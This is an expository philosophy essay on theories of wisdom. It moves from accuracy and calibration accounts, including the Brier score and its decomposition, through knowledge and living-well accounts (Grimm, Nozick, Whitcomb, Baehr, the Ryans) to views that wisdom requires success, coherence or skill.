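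Suppose that Magoo knows whatever follows from the things he knows, and that the KK principle is true of him. Then he knows that he knows that the tree is not 1 inch tall. If the tree were 2 inches tall, he would not know that it is not 1 inch tall, so he can work out, and therefore knows, that it is not 2 inches tall. By the same reasoning he knows that it is not 3 inches tall, then not 4, and after 665 steps he knows that it is not 666 inches tall. But he cannot know that, because the tree is 666 inches tall.

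A supporter of the KK principle can avoid the argument's conclusion by denying that Magoo knows everything that follows from what he knows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two more drastic options: claiming that no true belief is knowledge, or that every true belief is. Giving up the KK principle looks less drastic than either of those, but it is harder to choose between giving up the principle and giving up the assumption about Magoo.

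None of this strictly refutes the exact version, which requires a wise person to believe that she knows but does not require her to know that she knows. To meet it, however, the forgetful man would have to stop believing that he knew the date on the very day he stopped knowing it, although he cannot detect the change. He could do this only by luck, which is a strange thing to require for wisdom. The degree version does require knowledge of what one knows, so no one with ordinary human powers is likely to meet it completely. This is a minor problem, because the failures occur near the boundary between knowing and not knowing, and a person who is right everywhere else can still score very highly.

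### The cautious person and the grains of sand

Moving to degrees does not answer the main objection to accuracy, which applies to all three versions. Ryan describes a person who knows very little, and nothing important. Nobody would go to her for information or advice. But she is cautious and believes she knows only what she does know (or, for the justified version, only what she is justified in believing). She is therefore perfectly accurate, but plainly not wise. Ben is nearly such a person, and a newborn baby who knew nothing and had no beliefs about her own knowledge would meet the exact version.

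Whitcomb raises the same objection to the degree version. He imagines someone who knows just enough to get by in life, but who also knows many or all of the facts about what she does and does not know. To know that she doesn't know whether some tax is just, she has to understand the question, and someone who understood every question she could not answer would have a remarkable mind. A defender might therefore insist that she is wise. This seems rather generous, because although she would be an excellent judge of which questions were still open, someone who has to decide by Friday whether to move an ailing parent into a care home needs more than that.

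Another possible reply is that wisdom is accuracy plus a large amount of knowledge. Whitcomb responds with a second case, in which the same person also knows a vast number of trivial facts, such as the exact distance between every two grains of sand on earth. She knows each of these facts, knows that she knows it, and knows where her knowledge ends, but she might still be unwise. Whitcomb concludes that wisdom is neither accuracy nor accuracy combined with a large amount of knowledge.

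The case is fanciful, but the judgement about it is hard to dispute, and some ordinary people resemble her. A man who has memorised every railway timetable since 1950, and who never claims to know anything else, is accurate and knows a great deal, but few people would consult him about anything except trains.

Even if a defender restricts the account to important matters, such as justice, grief, money and health, a person who knows nothing about them could still count as wise. As long as she does not think she knows anything about them, she is fully accurate about what she knows. To exclude her, the definition has to require that a wise person know some of the important things, and it then depends mostly on knowledge rather than accuracy.

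Ryan still keeps part of the account. She suggests that wise people may have to meet the no-overclaiming condition in its justified form, thinking they have knowledge only when their beliefs are highly justified. She does not keep the no-disowning condition, although there is a practical case for it, since Cleo would send away 60 people she could have helped. In discussing humility, Ryan remarks that an overly modest person might decide badly or keep useful knowledge to herself.

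### Confidence in proportion to evidence

All three versions treat knowledge as something a person either claims or does not claim, but most advice comes with some degree of confidence. A doctor may be nearly sure that a lump is harmless and only fairly sure that a drug will help. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume gave a standard that suits such cases: "A wise man, therefore, proportions his belief to the evidence." He reasoned that some events have always gone together in our experience and others less consistently, so our confidence should range from the highest certainty to the weakest probability.

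Hume's maxim, read as an account of accuracy, suggests that S is wise to the extent that her confidence in each proposition matches the strength of her evidence for it. This version develops the justified one by treating both belief and justification as matters of degree, and it avoids some of the earlier problems. Anna can be 99.9999% confident that her lottery ticket will lose without deciding whether she knows it. The forgetful man's confidence can fade with his memory, and he need not identify the day his knowledge ended. People may also be better able to tell what they believe than whether they know it. De Rizzo argues that Williamson's argument about the tree does not extend straightforwardly from knowledge to belief.

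However, an investigator cannot directly measure the strength of a person's evidence. The investigator can only collect many of the person's claims, note how confident the person was in each, and see how many were true. A person is perfectly calibrated if, at every level of confidence she uses, the share of true claims equals that level. For example, 80% of the claims she makes with 80% confidence are true.

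Calibration does not fully meet Hume's standard that a wise person proportions belief to the evidence. A forecaster who knows that it rains on 30% of days can predict a 30% chance of rain every morning without looking outside. Over a year she will be well calibrated, but she will have ignored most of the evidence available to her.

### The Brier score

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, can tell this lazy forecaster from a better one. For each of N yes-or-no questions, let f be the probability that the forecaster gives to "yes", and let o be 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it turns out to be no. The score is the average squared difference between them:

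Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Zero is the best possible score and 1 is the worst. Because the error is squared, a forecaster expects to score best by reporting her real confidence. If her real confidence in "yes" is q and she reports f, she should expect a score of q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f². This simplifies to (f − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when f = q.

Another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts. Group the questions by the probability the forecaster gave. In a group of n questions that all received the probability f, let r be the share whose answer was yes, and let b be the share of yes answers among all N questions. Then:

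Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability = (1/N) × Σ n(f − r)², adding up over the groups. This measures the gap between stated confidence and results, so, despite its name, a lower figure is better, and zero means perfect calibration.
- Resolution = (1/N) × Σ n(r − b)². This measures how well the forecaster separates the questions whose answer is yes from those whose answer is no, and a higher figure is better.
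- Uncertainty = b(1 − b). This depends only on the questions and is the same for everybody who answers them.

If exactly half of the questions in a set have the answer yes, the uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. One forecaster says 50% every time. She is perfectly calibrated, because half of the answers are yes, but she has no resolution and scores 0.25. Another says 90% on half of the questions and 10% on the rest, and the answer is yes at those rates. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her resolution is (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16, so she scores 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. The table adds two forecasters who are badly calibrated in opposite directions.

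| Forecaster | How often the answer she favours is right | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | favours neither | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Says 90% or 10% | 90% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Says 60% or 40% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Says 100% or 0% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The forecaster who always says 50% is a numerical version of the philosophers' cautious person. She needs to know only that half of the answers are yes, and on calibration alone she ties with a forecaster who can usually tell which ones. She may even satisfy Hume's maxim, if she has no evidence about any particular question. The Brier score ranks her last of the four, below the forecaster who says 60% when she could say 90%, who resembles Cleo, and the one who is always certain and wrong a fifth of the time, who resembles Dan. That ranking seems right if the aim is to find somebody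 worth consulting, but it means that the score measures more than accuracy about oneself, because resolution rewards knowledge about the world.

The grains of sand are still a problem. Suppose Whitcomb's expert on sand is asked whether various pairs of grains are more than a kilometre apart, and half of the answers are yes. The expert would correctly answer 100% or 0% every time and get a perfect score of zero. A good family doctor who scored 0.09 on questions about her patients' recovery would rank lower, although far more people would have reason to consult her.

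Comparisons across different sets of questions are unreliable even without such unusual experts. If 95% of the answers in a set are yes, a forecaster can say 95% every time and score 0.0475, which beats the 0.09 of the skilful forecaster in the table. Giving everyone the same questions solves that problem, but somebody still has to choose the questions. An examiner could also weight each question by its importance before averaging. The formula doesn't supply the weights, so the examiner needs some view of what a wise person ought to know in order to choose them.

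## Wisdom as knowledge

The knowledge account holds that people are wise because they know things that matter. It therefore excludes both the cautious person who knows almost nothing and the expert on grains of sand.

Philosophers who accept the account disagree about which knowledge does matter. Sharon Ryan stated the two main options in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

- The factual-knowledge account: S is wise if and only if S has extensive factual knowledge about science, history, philosophy, literature, music and so on.
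- The living-well account: S is wise if and only if S knows how to live well.

Some philosophers require both kinds of knowledge, and others think that each makes a person wise in a different sense.

### Extensive knowledge of the world

The factual-knowledge account descends from Aristotle's theoretical wisdom, which has two elements. *Nous* is an immediate grasp of the most fundamental principles, which explain why all the others hold. *Episteme*, usually translated as "scientific knowledge", is what a person deduces from those principles. A geometer, for example, sees that the axioms are true and proves theorems from them, but few philosophers now think that science as a whole works like this. Whitcomb points out that a person can get a deep knowledge of physics from experience, without rational intuition of first principles, and he would still call that person theoretically wise.

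Ryan kept the general idea of Aristotle's view but dropped his claim that scientific knowledge is always of necessary truths. She also added history and the arts, so her wise person would know about Mozart's life and works and Plato's theory of justice. This shifts the emphasis from depth to breadth. A quiz champion who can recite facts about every subject but explain none of them would do well on Ryan's version and badly on Aristotle's.

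In René Descartes' version of this account, wisdom comes in degrees. He wrote in the preface to his *Principles of Philosophy* that only God is perfectly wise, because only God knows the truth of all things, and that people are more or less wise according to how much they know of "the most important truths". The being with godlike knowledge, which was a problem for the humility account, is wise on this version because of what it knows. Descartes' version can also include knowledge of how to live, since truths about this are presumably among the most important.

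The main objection is that some very learned people are not wise. Swartwood describes Glenda, a scientist who has mastered chemistry, psychology, physics, biology and mathematics. She has no idea how to handle a conflict with people, she is casually cruel, and she values the most minor academic achievement above everything else. If she has also read some history and philosophy, Glenda meets the factual-knowledge condition about as well as anyone could, but hardly anyone would call her wise without qualification.

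More facts of the same kind would not help Glenda. She already knows psychology, so she can probably predict how a cruel remark will affect a colleague. According to Swartwood, she understands how things are but not how people ought to live. A defender of the factual-knowledge account could reply that "cruelty is bad" is one more fact, which she has missed. But that one missing fact would then outweigh her knowledge of five sciences, so the defender would be conceding that knowledge of how to live matters most.

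Extensive factual knowledge could still be necessary for wisdom. Sharon Ryan later argued that without this requirement too many people would count as wise, since plenty of people have justified beliefs about how to live. According to the 2026 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shane Ryan replies that it would be simpler to require something better than justified belief about living well. He also thinks that some people in the distant past could have been wise, and some people today could be, while knowing little or nothing of modern physics and chemistry. An example might be a grandmother in a village without a school whom three generations have consulted about their marriages and quarrels. Her case seems about as clear as Glenda's. If both judgements are right, academic learning is neither sufficient nor necessary for the kind of wisdom people look for in an adviser.

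### Nozick and Kekes on living well

"Knowing how to live well" is vague, and the American philosopher Robert Nozick did more than most to make it specific. In a 1989 essay, he said that wisdom is what a person needs to understand to live well, cope with the central problems of human life and avoid its dangers. His long list of what this includes falls roughly into five groups.

- Ends: the most important goals and values, the true value of things, and when one has achieved a goal sufficiently.
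- Means: how to reach these goals without too great a cost, how to recognise and avoid dangers, and how to improve oneself, one's relationships and society.
- People: how different types of people act and why, and what one's own real motives are.
- Limits: what is not feasible, which limitations are unavoidable and how to accept them, and how stubborn facts, institutions and human nature can be.
- Timing and fortune: what is appropriate when, when to take a long view, and how to cope with life's tragedies and dilemmas as well as its major good things.

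Some of these items are easy to overlook. A surgeon who keeps taking extra shifts for years after paying off her house may have sensible goals and know how to reach them, but she doesn't know that she has done enough.

Whitcomb objects to Nozick's definition of wisdom as what people need to understand to live well. Suppose a monk and a mother of five both live well, guided by quite different beliefs. Neither set of beliefs is necessary for living well, because the other would do instead. Whitcomb concludes that no set is necessary, so by this definition nobody could be wise. This seems a little hasty, because the two sets may overlap. For instance, both the monk and the mother may have to know that resentment will make them miserable. Nozick could say that wisdom consists of whatever all the sets that guide people to live well share.

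But the overlap might be very small, and Whitcomb offers a simpler solution. He says that a person who knows how to live well knows that achieving certain sets of ends is enough for a good life, and also knows some means of achieving them. The monk and the mother can both meet this condition in their own ways. A man who can get whatever he wants but has no idea what to want does not meet it, and neither does someone who can describe a good life but has no idea how to reach one.

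The philosopher John Kekes, who also takes a practical view, wrote in 1983 that a wise man knows how to construct a pattern that is likely, given the human situation, to lead to a good life. Knowing how to construct a pattern adds to Nozick's list, because a woman might understand the value of her work, her marriage and caring for her father, and still be unable to fit them into one life. The word "likely" allows for a good pattern to fail through bad luck.

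### Grimm's three conditions

Stephen Grimm's *Wisdom* (2015) breaks knowing how to live well into three kinds of knowledge, each of which he thinks is necessary for wisdom:

1. Importance: knowledge of what is good or important for well-being.
2. Standing: knowledge of where one stands relative to what is good or important for well-being.
3. Strategy: knowledge of a strategy for obtaining it.

Importance is mostly a matter of relative weight. *Wisdom in Theology* (Grimm 2014) describes two sisters who have held grudges against each other for years because each thinks keeping her pride is more important than apologising. One comes to see that the peace of the family matters more, while the other refuses to reconsider. The first sister now seems wiser, and the obvious explanation is that she better understands what is important.

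This condition also helps explain why people associate wisdom with age. Someone who thinks losing his job would be one of the worst things that could happen to him may lose it, struggle through, and realise that losing his friends or his health would have been much worse. But people can also draw the wrong lesson from experience. Grimm mentions a person who concludes from a bad break-up that he should never trust anyone again.

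The argument for the standing condition uses the example of a husband called Smith. He rightly believes that a loving, respectful relationship with his wife is important to his well-being, but wrongly believes that he has one. His selfishness has been damaging the marriage for years, and he does nothing about it because he doesn't see a problem. Smith seems foolish even though he is right about what matters.

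Grimm connects Smith with the craftsmen in the *Apology*, who thought they already had the knowledge that matters most. The standing condition therefore keeps part of the accuracy account, but it requires accuracy only about things that matter, including a marriage as well as one's own knowledge. A person who misjudges how much she knows about railway timetables can still meet the condition.

To show that wisdom requires a strategy, Grimm imagines a supposed sage who knows that tranquillity is crucial to well-being and that he is far from tranquil, but doesn't know how to become so. He would make a poor adviser. The Stoics had a strategy with several layers. They sought tranquillity by not desiring things beyond their control, and weakened those desires by reminding themselves that health, reputation and loved ones do not last. A strategy can also be much more general. Grimm takes the Talmud's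 remark that the wise man learns from all people as a strategy for finding other strategies.

Grimm leaves open whether the three conditions are sufficient for wisdom. He thinks a wise person may also have to apply her knowledge, though he is unsure whether anyone could have all three kinds without applying it. He also distinguishes complete wisdom from "incipient" wisdom. Complete wisdom requires a person to have attained the goods in question, and perhaps nobody has it. People who are on the way there have incipient wisdom, which comes in degrees and is what his three conditions describe. On Grimm's reading, Socrates had incipient wisdom because he knew that understanding justice and goodness was important, knew that he lacked this understanding, and had a strategy for getting it, which was to question everyone he could find.

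The theory leaves open what well-being is and whose well-being matters. Grimm argues that a wise person who cares only about herself is close to a contradiction in terms, as is a wise person willing to sacrifice future generations to benefit her own. If so, knowing how to live well includes knowing what a community needs to flourish. He suggests more tentatively that wisdom must also involve some understanding of human well-being, because a person who understood only what is good for snails would be wise only about snails.

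Grimm leaves well-being undefined, and he accepts that people who disagree about what is good for human beings will therefore disagree about who is wise. If wisdom requires knowing what is important for well-being, there must be facts about well-being to know. Grimm thinks philosophers who doubt that such facts exist, such as the twentieth-century logical positivists, will tend to lose interest in wisdom. This would give a reason for the neglect of wisdom that Whitcomb complained about, although Grimm says the idea needs serious historical work.

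### Two people who live equally well

Whitcomb thinks even the best version of the living-well account leaves something out. He asks readers to choose the best non-practical knowledge, such as fundamental metaphysics or physics, and then describes two people, A and B, who know equally much about how to live well. A also has all of this other knowledge, while B has very little or none. Whitcomb would certainly say that A is wiser. If so, wisdom cannot be practical knowledge alone.

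He then asks whether B is more foolish than A. B seems not to be, since almost everyone lacks deep scientific and philosophical knowledge, and most people are not particularly foolish. But if foolishness is the absence of wisdom, and B is no more foolish than A, then A should be no wiser than B.

Whitcomb resolves the conflict by concluding that practical and theoretical wisdom are different kinds of wisdom. He suggests that, in this case, talk of wisdom brings theoretical wisdom to mind, while talk of foolishness brings practical wisdom to mind. Someone who is theoretically wise about chemistry, for example, knows the fundamental chemical structures and the laws of their interaction, and can use them to explain what happens in a particular flask. The more fundamental a person's explanatory knowledge of a subject is, the wiser she is about it. The expert on sand gains no wisdom from knowing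 the distances between grains, because those distances explain little.

The conflict may arise only because "more foolish" misleadingly suggests that B is a fool. Similarly, it sounds wrong to call a millionaire poorer than a billionaire, because "poorer" suggests that the millionaire is poor, but nobody concludes that there are two kinds of wealth. If so, A could simply be wiser than B, although the living-well account would still face a counterexample.

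Shane Ryan rejects the judgement that A is wiser. He denies that someone who does a bit better in, say, chemistry intuitively seems wiser for it, and adds that knowledge of living well already explains why wise people give good advice. Much depends on what extra knowledge the reader imagines A has. If A knows all the truths of metaphysics, including whether there is a god or an afterlife, she seems impressively wise, but it is hard to believe that she knows no more than B about how to live. If her extra knowledge is only of chemistry, it is much easier to suppose that the two have equal practical knowledge, but then many readers will probably side with Ryan. The example is most persuasive when it is hardest to accept that A and B have equal practical knowledge, so it is fairly weak evidence for a second kind of wisdom.

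### Wisdom in a domain and wisdom in general

Jason Baehr has defended theoretical wisdom in more detail. In *Two Types of Wisdom* (2012), he rejects several familiar ways of separating it from practical wisdom and offers a more complex one. In *Intellectual Virtues and Truth, Understanding, and Wisdom* (2018), he argues that theoretical wisdom is a plausible aim for traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness, which many philosophers had taken to aim only at believing truths and avoiding errors.

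Grimm quotes a general definition from one of Baehr's unpublished manuscripts. To be wise about a domain D, a person must:

1. know what is basic or fundamental in D;
2. understand how the other elements of D relate to the basic ones;
3. be competent at applying this perspective to new cases and questions in D; and
4. be disposed to respond appropriately to the judgements she reaches.

This view is close to Aquinas's account of the wise architect, and it easily allows for wise botanists and historians. On this view, living well is just one domain among many. Grimm takes Baehr and Whitcomb to imply that nobody is wise in general, only wise in particular domains, and he gives three arguments against this.

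The simplest argument that wisdom doesn't always belong to a domain is that people can sensibly say "He is a wise stock analyst, but he isn't really wise." If wisdom always belonged to a domain, that should sound as odd as "Barbara is a history professor, but she isn't really a professor," which makes no sense because every professor is a professor of something.

Another argument is that people asked for an example of a wise person nearly always name a moral or spiritual leader and rarely a great scientist, whereas people asked for an example of a colour might name red, blue or yellow. Nobody needs to ask, "Wise about what?" Grimm also points out that some important subjects do not seem to allow for wisdom. People speak of wise gardeners and wise baseball managers, but it sounds like a mistake to call someone wise about logic or mathematics, however deeply she understands them.

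Baehr could answer the arguments about the stock analyst and the examples by saying that "wisdom" refers to one domain by default. "She has a doctorate in history, but she isn't really a doctor" also makes sense, because "doctor" usually means a physician, yet her doctorate is genuine. The argument about mathematics is harder to answer this way, because the definition seems to fit a great mathematician easily.

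Grimm himself proposes that knowing how to live well is the central, or "focal", meaning of wisdom, and that other uses extend it. He borrows the model from Aristotle. Bodies are healthy in the central sense, while soup and exercise are healthy only because they contribute to bodily health. Grimm admits that the comparison is inexact, because being wise about stocks need not help anyone live well. A stock analyst counts as wise because he resembles a person who knows how to live well. He can tell what is more and less important in a field where information is scarce and there is no formula to follow. Grimm thinks nobody is wise about mathematics because proof can settle its questions with certainty.

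He also tries to keep a place for theoretical wisdom. Wise people typically regard a deep understanding of the world as an important good, so a person who gains it has achieved part of what wise people aim for. Many traditions also hold that a good life is in harmony with nature, which gives people a practical reason to learn what nature is like. On this view, A might be wiser than B after all.

The appeal to important goods may apply too widely, though. Friendship and health are also important for well-being, but recovering from an illness does not in itself make a person wiser. Grimm would need to explain why gaining understanding adds to a person's wisdom when gaining other goods does not. He could say that wisdom is a kind of knowledge, so only gains in knowledge count, but this brings him closer to the view that understanding makes people wise whether or not it helps them live well.

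### The emergency airway

If wisdom includes knowing a strategy for obtaining what is good, it is unclear how detailed the strategy has to be. Shane Ryan and Sharon Ryan, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compare two people who know the same things about living well, except that one knows more about how to pierce a choking person's neck to create an emergency airway. This knowledge could matter enormously to somebody's well-being, but it seems very odd to say that it makes someone wiser. Grimm's strategy condition does not obviously exclude it from counting toward wisdom.

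Very general knowledge is not enough for wisdom either. Philosophers have several theories of well-being, including hedonism, which holds that only pleasure or enjoyment is ultimately good for people. A philosopher who knew which theory was correct, and nothing else about how to live, could not tell a friend what to do about a failing business.

The two Ryans consider that the problem may have no solution. They also consider restricting wisdom to general knowledge, which they think would fit Aristotle's account of practical wisdom, but a wise person could then give only rather limited advice. Swartwood would probably find that limit unacceptable. He describes someone who produces inspiring platitudes but blunders through every situation in his own life, and denies that such a person is practically wise.

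However, Aristotle's account may not require the restriction. He contrasts considering the whole of life with serving one part of it, such as health, and a person can consider the whole of life while making a very specific decision. One of Swartwood's examples is Maryam, a teacher who suspects that her friend Jules's three-year-old son is autistic. Jules distrusts psychologists and has made clear that she does not want Maryam's opinion, but early help could make a great difference to the boy. In deciding whether to speak, Maryam has to weigh a friendship, a child's future and the strain on a marriage. Her decision is as specific as one about an airway puncture, but it concerns what matters most overall.

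Maryam sees that there is a decision to make only because her job has taught her something about autism, so specialist knowledge still affects how well she advises her friend. Whitcomb says that knowledge of how to live well leads to good advice when a person combines it with the right background information. This suggests that facts about autism and airways are background information that a wise person uses, and that wisdom includes knowing when to look for such information and what to do with it. Some facts, such as those about how people grieve or why they lie, are harder to classify because they could count as either background information or part of wisdom.

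### An examination or a hard choice

A test of wisdom as factual knowledge would be a broad examination in science, history, philosophy and the arts. It would be easy to mark because most of the questions would have agreed answers, although the examiner would still have to decide how much weight to give each subject, such as music compared with thermodynamics. To test deep understanding as well as breadth, the examiner would need new problems that candidates could not solve from memory alone. For example, a chemistry student might have to explain an unfamiliar reaction from basic principles.

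To test an agent against the living-well account, an evaluator would ask it for advice on hard choices such as Maryam's. Swartwood also describes Gloria, a Mexican mother who cannot earn enough to support her two young children. She is considering entering the United States illegally to work, which would mean either leaving the children with their grandparents or taking them on a dangerous journey. The evaluator could use the three conditions to check whether the agent's answer gives the right weight to what is at stake, shows a realistic view of Gloria's situation, and offers her a workable plan.

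Suppose that A, B and Glenda take both tests and get these marks out of 100.

| | Broad examination | Advice on hard choices |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 60 |
| B | 10 | 60 |
| Glenda | 95 | 10 |

On the factual-knowledge account, A and Glenda are equally wise and B comes last. On the living-well account, A and B are equally wise and Glenda comes last. Under Whitcomb's theory, the two kinds of wisdom would be scored separately. A is at least as wise as the others in both ways, but B and Glenda can't be ranked overall because each is wiser than the other in one way. Someone who needs help with a family crisis should still go to B rather than Glenda.

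The advice test is much harder to mark. It has no answer key, so the markers themselves need to know something about how to live well. If there are several ways to live well, there may also be several good answers to Gloria's question. The test may also underrate people who make excellent decisions but cannot explain them. Swartwood has compared practical wisdom to the skill of an expert firefighter, who relies partly on intuition. The two Ryans reply that people expect the wise to give advice as well as choose well, so they think a candidate who cannot explain her decisions should lose marks.

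Smith, the complacent husband, might do very well on such a test. He knows that a loving marriage is important, and he may be good at spotting selfishness in other husbands. An investigator would have to ask him about his own marriage, and then ask his wife, to discover that he does not know where he stands.

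## Wisdom as knowledge put into action

Suppose Smith finds out the truth about his marriage, works out what he needs to change, and carries on exactly as before. He now knows what matters, where he stands and what to do about it, so he meets all three of Grimm's conditions, yet he hardly seems wiser than when he knew less. Sharon Ryan argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a person could meet any of the conditions based on humility, accuracy or knowledge and still behave wildly recklessly, and that wildly reckless people are not wise, however much they know about life.

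The simplest repair is to add the success condition: S is wise if and only if S knows how to live well and S is successful at living well. Other philosophers agree that knowledge is not enough but add something different to it:

- Success through knowledge: S lives well because S knows how to.
- Coherence: S's actions fit S's values and S's understanding of what it is to live well.
- Reliable good choice: S reliably chooses well, thanks to a virtue or a skill.
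- Appreciation: S values living well.
- Commitment: S is committed to living well, even if S does not manage it.

### Success and its causes

In her older encyclopedia entry, Ryan lists Aristotle, Kekes, Nozick, Valerie Tiberius and Linda Zagzebski as philosophers who would accept something like the success condition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2026 entry, she and Shane Ryan instead place all of them except Aristotle with the coherence version. The texts can be read either way. Kekes, for example, wrote that wisdom "ought also to show in the man who has it", which could mean that wisdom shows in how his life goes or only in how he acts.

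Nozick seems to require that a wise person live by her knowledge, but not that things turn out well for her. Cheng-hung Tsai (2023), in *Wisdom as Knowing How to Live Well*, quotes Nozick's remark that nobody would call a person wise who gave good advice to others but lived foolishly himself. Nozick suggests that being wise may simply be living a certain way because of what one understands, with nothing further needed to connect the understanding to the life. Tsai also quotes him as saying that wisdom does not guarantee success in reaching life's important goals, just as a high probability does not guarantee truth.

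Ryan's own first theory was stricter. In her 1996 chapter, according to Whitcomb, she held that a wise person:

1. is a free agent;
2. knows how to live well;
3. does live well; and
4. lives well because of her knowledge of how to live well.

The fourth condition matters when a person knows how to live well and does so, but not because of what she knows. A woman might know how to live well but be too timid to act on her knowledge, so her sister chooses her job, house and friends, and chooses well. The woman meets the simple success condition because she has the knowledge and lives well, but the wisdom in her life seems to be mostly her sister's.

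Three years later, Ryan (1999), in *What is Wisdom?*, dropped every condition except knowledge and added appreciation of the true value of living well. Whitcomb thinks she was right to drop the others, and he gives his own reasons. A wise person who suddenly lost her free will would still be wise, so wisdom does not require freedom. A wise person may also fail to live well, for example through bad luck, so wisdom does not require the third condition. It does not require the fourth either, since someone who does not live well cannot live well because of her knowledge.

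Ryan later changed this view. The combined definition in her 2007 encyclopedia entry again required success, and the theory she later replaced it with requires only a commitment to living rationally. These changes suggest that it is hard to define wisdom in a way that excludes reckless people without also excluding unlucky ones.

### Acting in line with one's values

Tiberius holds that a wise person lives the sort of life that she could sincerely endorse on reflection. Wise people examine how their lives are going and adjust when they notice a tension between their values and their conduct. This version does not depend on luck in the same way, because a flood can destroy a woman's house without creating such a tension.

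One difficulty is that a person can remove a tension in two ways. A man who values his children above everything but works every weekend could spend more time at home, or he could decide that his children matter less than he thought. Either change would make his life coherent. Tiberius can say that the man must be able to endorse the result sincerely, but some people sincerely endorse terrible things. Swartwood points out that a vindictive autocrat does not become virtuous by living up to his warped commitments.

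If a wise person must also know how to live well, the autocrat is not wise, because he does not know what is worth pursuing. But then his lack of knowledge excludes him, whether or not his life is coherent. The coherence that seems to matter for wisdom is between what a person does and what she correctly thinks best. By that standard, the reckless person's life is incoherent even if he enjoys it.

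### Virtue and skill

Zagzebski treats practical wisdom as a virtue, a settled excellence of character, that consists in good judgement about what to do and believe. Whitcomb reads her as holding that all practically wise people make good choices most of the time. This allows for mistakes and focuses on choices, which are more under a person's control than results.

Several philosophers think practical skill is the best model for such reliability. In Swartwood's version, wisdom is an expert decision-making skill with five parts: intuition, deliberation, metacognition (monitoring and steering one's own thinking), self-regulation and self-cultivation. The reckless person may deliberate very well but lack self-regulation, so on this theory he is missing part of the skill.

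Tsai claims more than a resemblance. He argues that wisdom is a species of skill, in the way that swimming is, and that a skill requires success. Someone who cannot move through water after trying is not a swimmer, even if she knows every fact about swimming that Michael Phelps knows. According to Tsai (2022), a wise person meets four conditions:

1. She knows that "overall attitude success", the success of her attitudes taken together, contributes to well-being or constitutes it.
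2. She knows the best means of achieving well-being.
3. She is reliably successful at acting and living well, in light of what she knows.
4. She knows why she is successful.

Both Ryans require wise people to give advice as well as choose well, and the fourth condition helps to meet this requirement. Tsai describes two levels of wisdom, a practical skill of living and a further skill of explaining it.

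Another objection is that a skill is only a capacity, which its owner can leave unused. A retired chess champion who never plays is still a superb player, but someone who has given up acting well does not seem to be superb at living. The 2026 encyclopedia entry reports Matt Stichter's reply that expert skill comes with motivation to pursue the practice's ends. This is plausible for people who are still practising, since few would put in the necessary years without caring about the result. It is less convincing for the retired champion, who may have come to hate chess.

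A skill also needs an aim, and people can pursue a bad aim skilfully. Stichter (2023) uses psychological theories that distinguish setting goals from striving for them, and notes that most people presumably get some conception of a flourishing life from the society that raised them. A son whose parents admired only money may become very good at pursuing it. Critics of the skill model say that skilled people do not have to deliberate about the final end of their skill, whereas a wise person does. Tsai replies that experts can and should deliberate about their ends. A surgeon who never asked whether an operation was worth the suffering would be a poor surgeon.

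The comparison is weakest on feedback. A chess player learns within hours whether her plan worked, but a woman who moves her father into a care home sees only how he gets on there, never how he would have got on at home. Tsai argues that this objection is less sound than it appears, and people clearly learn something from such decisions. But they learn slowly and can repeat the same mistake for decades.

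### Whether anyone can know how to live well and not do it

The reckless person is a counterexample to the knowledge account only if he knows how to live well. Some philosophers would deny that he does, for reasons that depend on the dispute about knowing-how and knowing-that. That dispute matters more here than elsewhere in the debate about wisdom.

If Stanley is right that knowing how is a kind of knowing-that, the reckless man could know how to live well just by knowing the relevant facts. In Tsai's account of Stanley's view, a novice has to stop and consult what she knows, while automatic mechanisms turn an expert's knowledge into action. If those mechanisms failed, the expert could still have the knowledge without acting on it, so a definition of wisdom would need to add a condition about conduct.

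The twentieth-century British philosopher Gilbert Ryle held that knowing how to do something is a disposition that shows itself in many different performances. Tsai applies this to living and concludes that someone who never lives well has no disposition to live well. If so, the reckless man knows a great deal about good lives but doesn't know how to live one. The success condition would then add almost nothing to the knowledge account, which, properly understood, would already contain it.

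In ordinary speech, "knowing how" to do something can mean being able to state the steps or being able to carry them out. A man who can recite a recipe but always burns the dinner knows how to cook it only in the first sense. The argument about recklessness is partly about which sense belongs in the definition of wisdom.

Weakness of will (Greek *akrasia*) raises the same question for single decisions. Swartwood describes Athena, who has promised to take a friend to an important and stressful medical appointment. She knows that she should go, but she could easily invent an excuse and spend the evening reading. If she stays at home, one could say that she has the knowledge but lacks the motivation. Susan Wolf's work on the virtues allows for this, because she argues that having one virtue requires knowing what all the others demand but does not require being motivated to do it.

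Other philosophers think Athena could not be wise and stay at home. They draw on Aristotle's distinction between a virtuous person and a merely continent one. Both do the right thing, but the continent person has to fight temptation first. They argue that if Athena fully saw that her friend's need mattered most, she would not even want to stay in. On this view, a wise person's grasp of what to do already includes the motivation to do it.

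Requiring a wise person to be free of temptation sets the standard remarkably high. A man who gave up drinking ten years ago may still want a drink every evening and walk home the long way to avoid the pub. His detour looks like a good example of practical wisdom. Even if a perfectly wise person would feel no temptation, knowing how to manage it seems to be a large part of the wisdom real people have.

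### Whitcomb's counterexamples

Whitcomb thinks that wisdom requires neither living well nor wanting to, and he supports this with four cases.

A person with ceaseless bad luck might make wise choices throughout her life and have every one of them end in tragedy. For example, she might move her children from a dangerous city to a quiet valley and lose her home in a landslide. She seems wise because her choices were wise, but she does not live well.

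Whitcomb imagines a wise man who knows how to live well and who values and desires the good life. To cure an otherwise terminal illness, the man has to take a medicine that makes him so depressed that he desires and values nothing except sitting alone in a dark room. Whitcomb thinks it would be unfair to say that the medicine had destroyed his wisdom. His doctor could rightly leave loss of wisdom off the list of risks. The man has kept all his knowledge, and visitors who pressed him might still get good advice.

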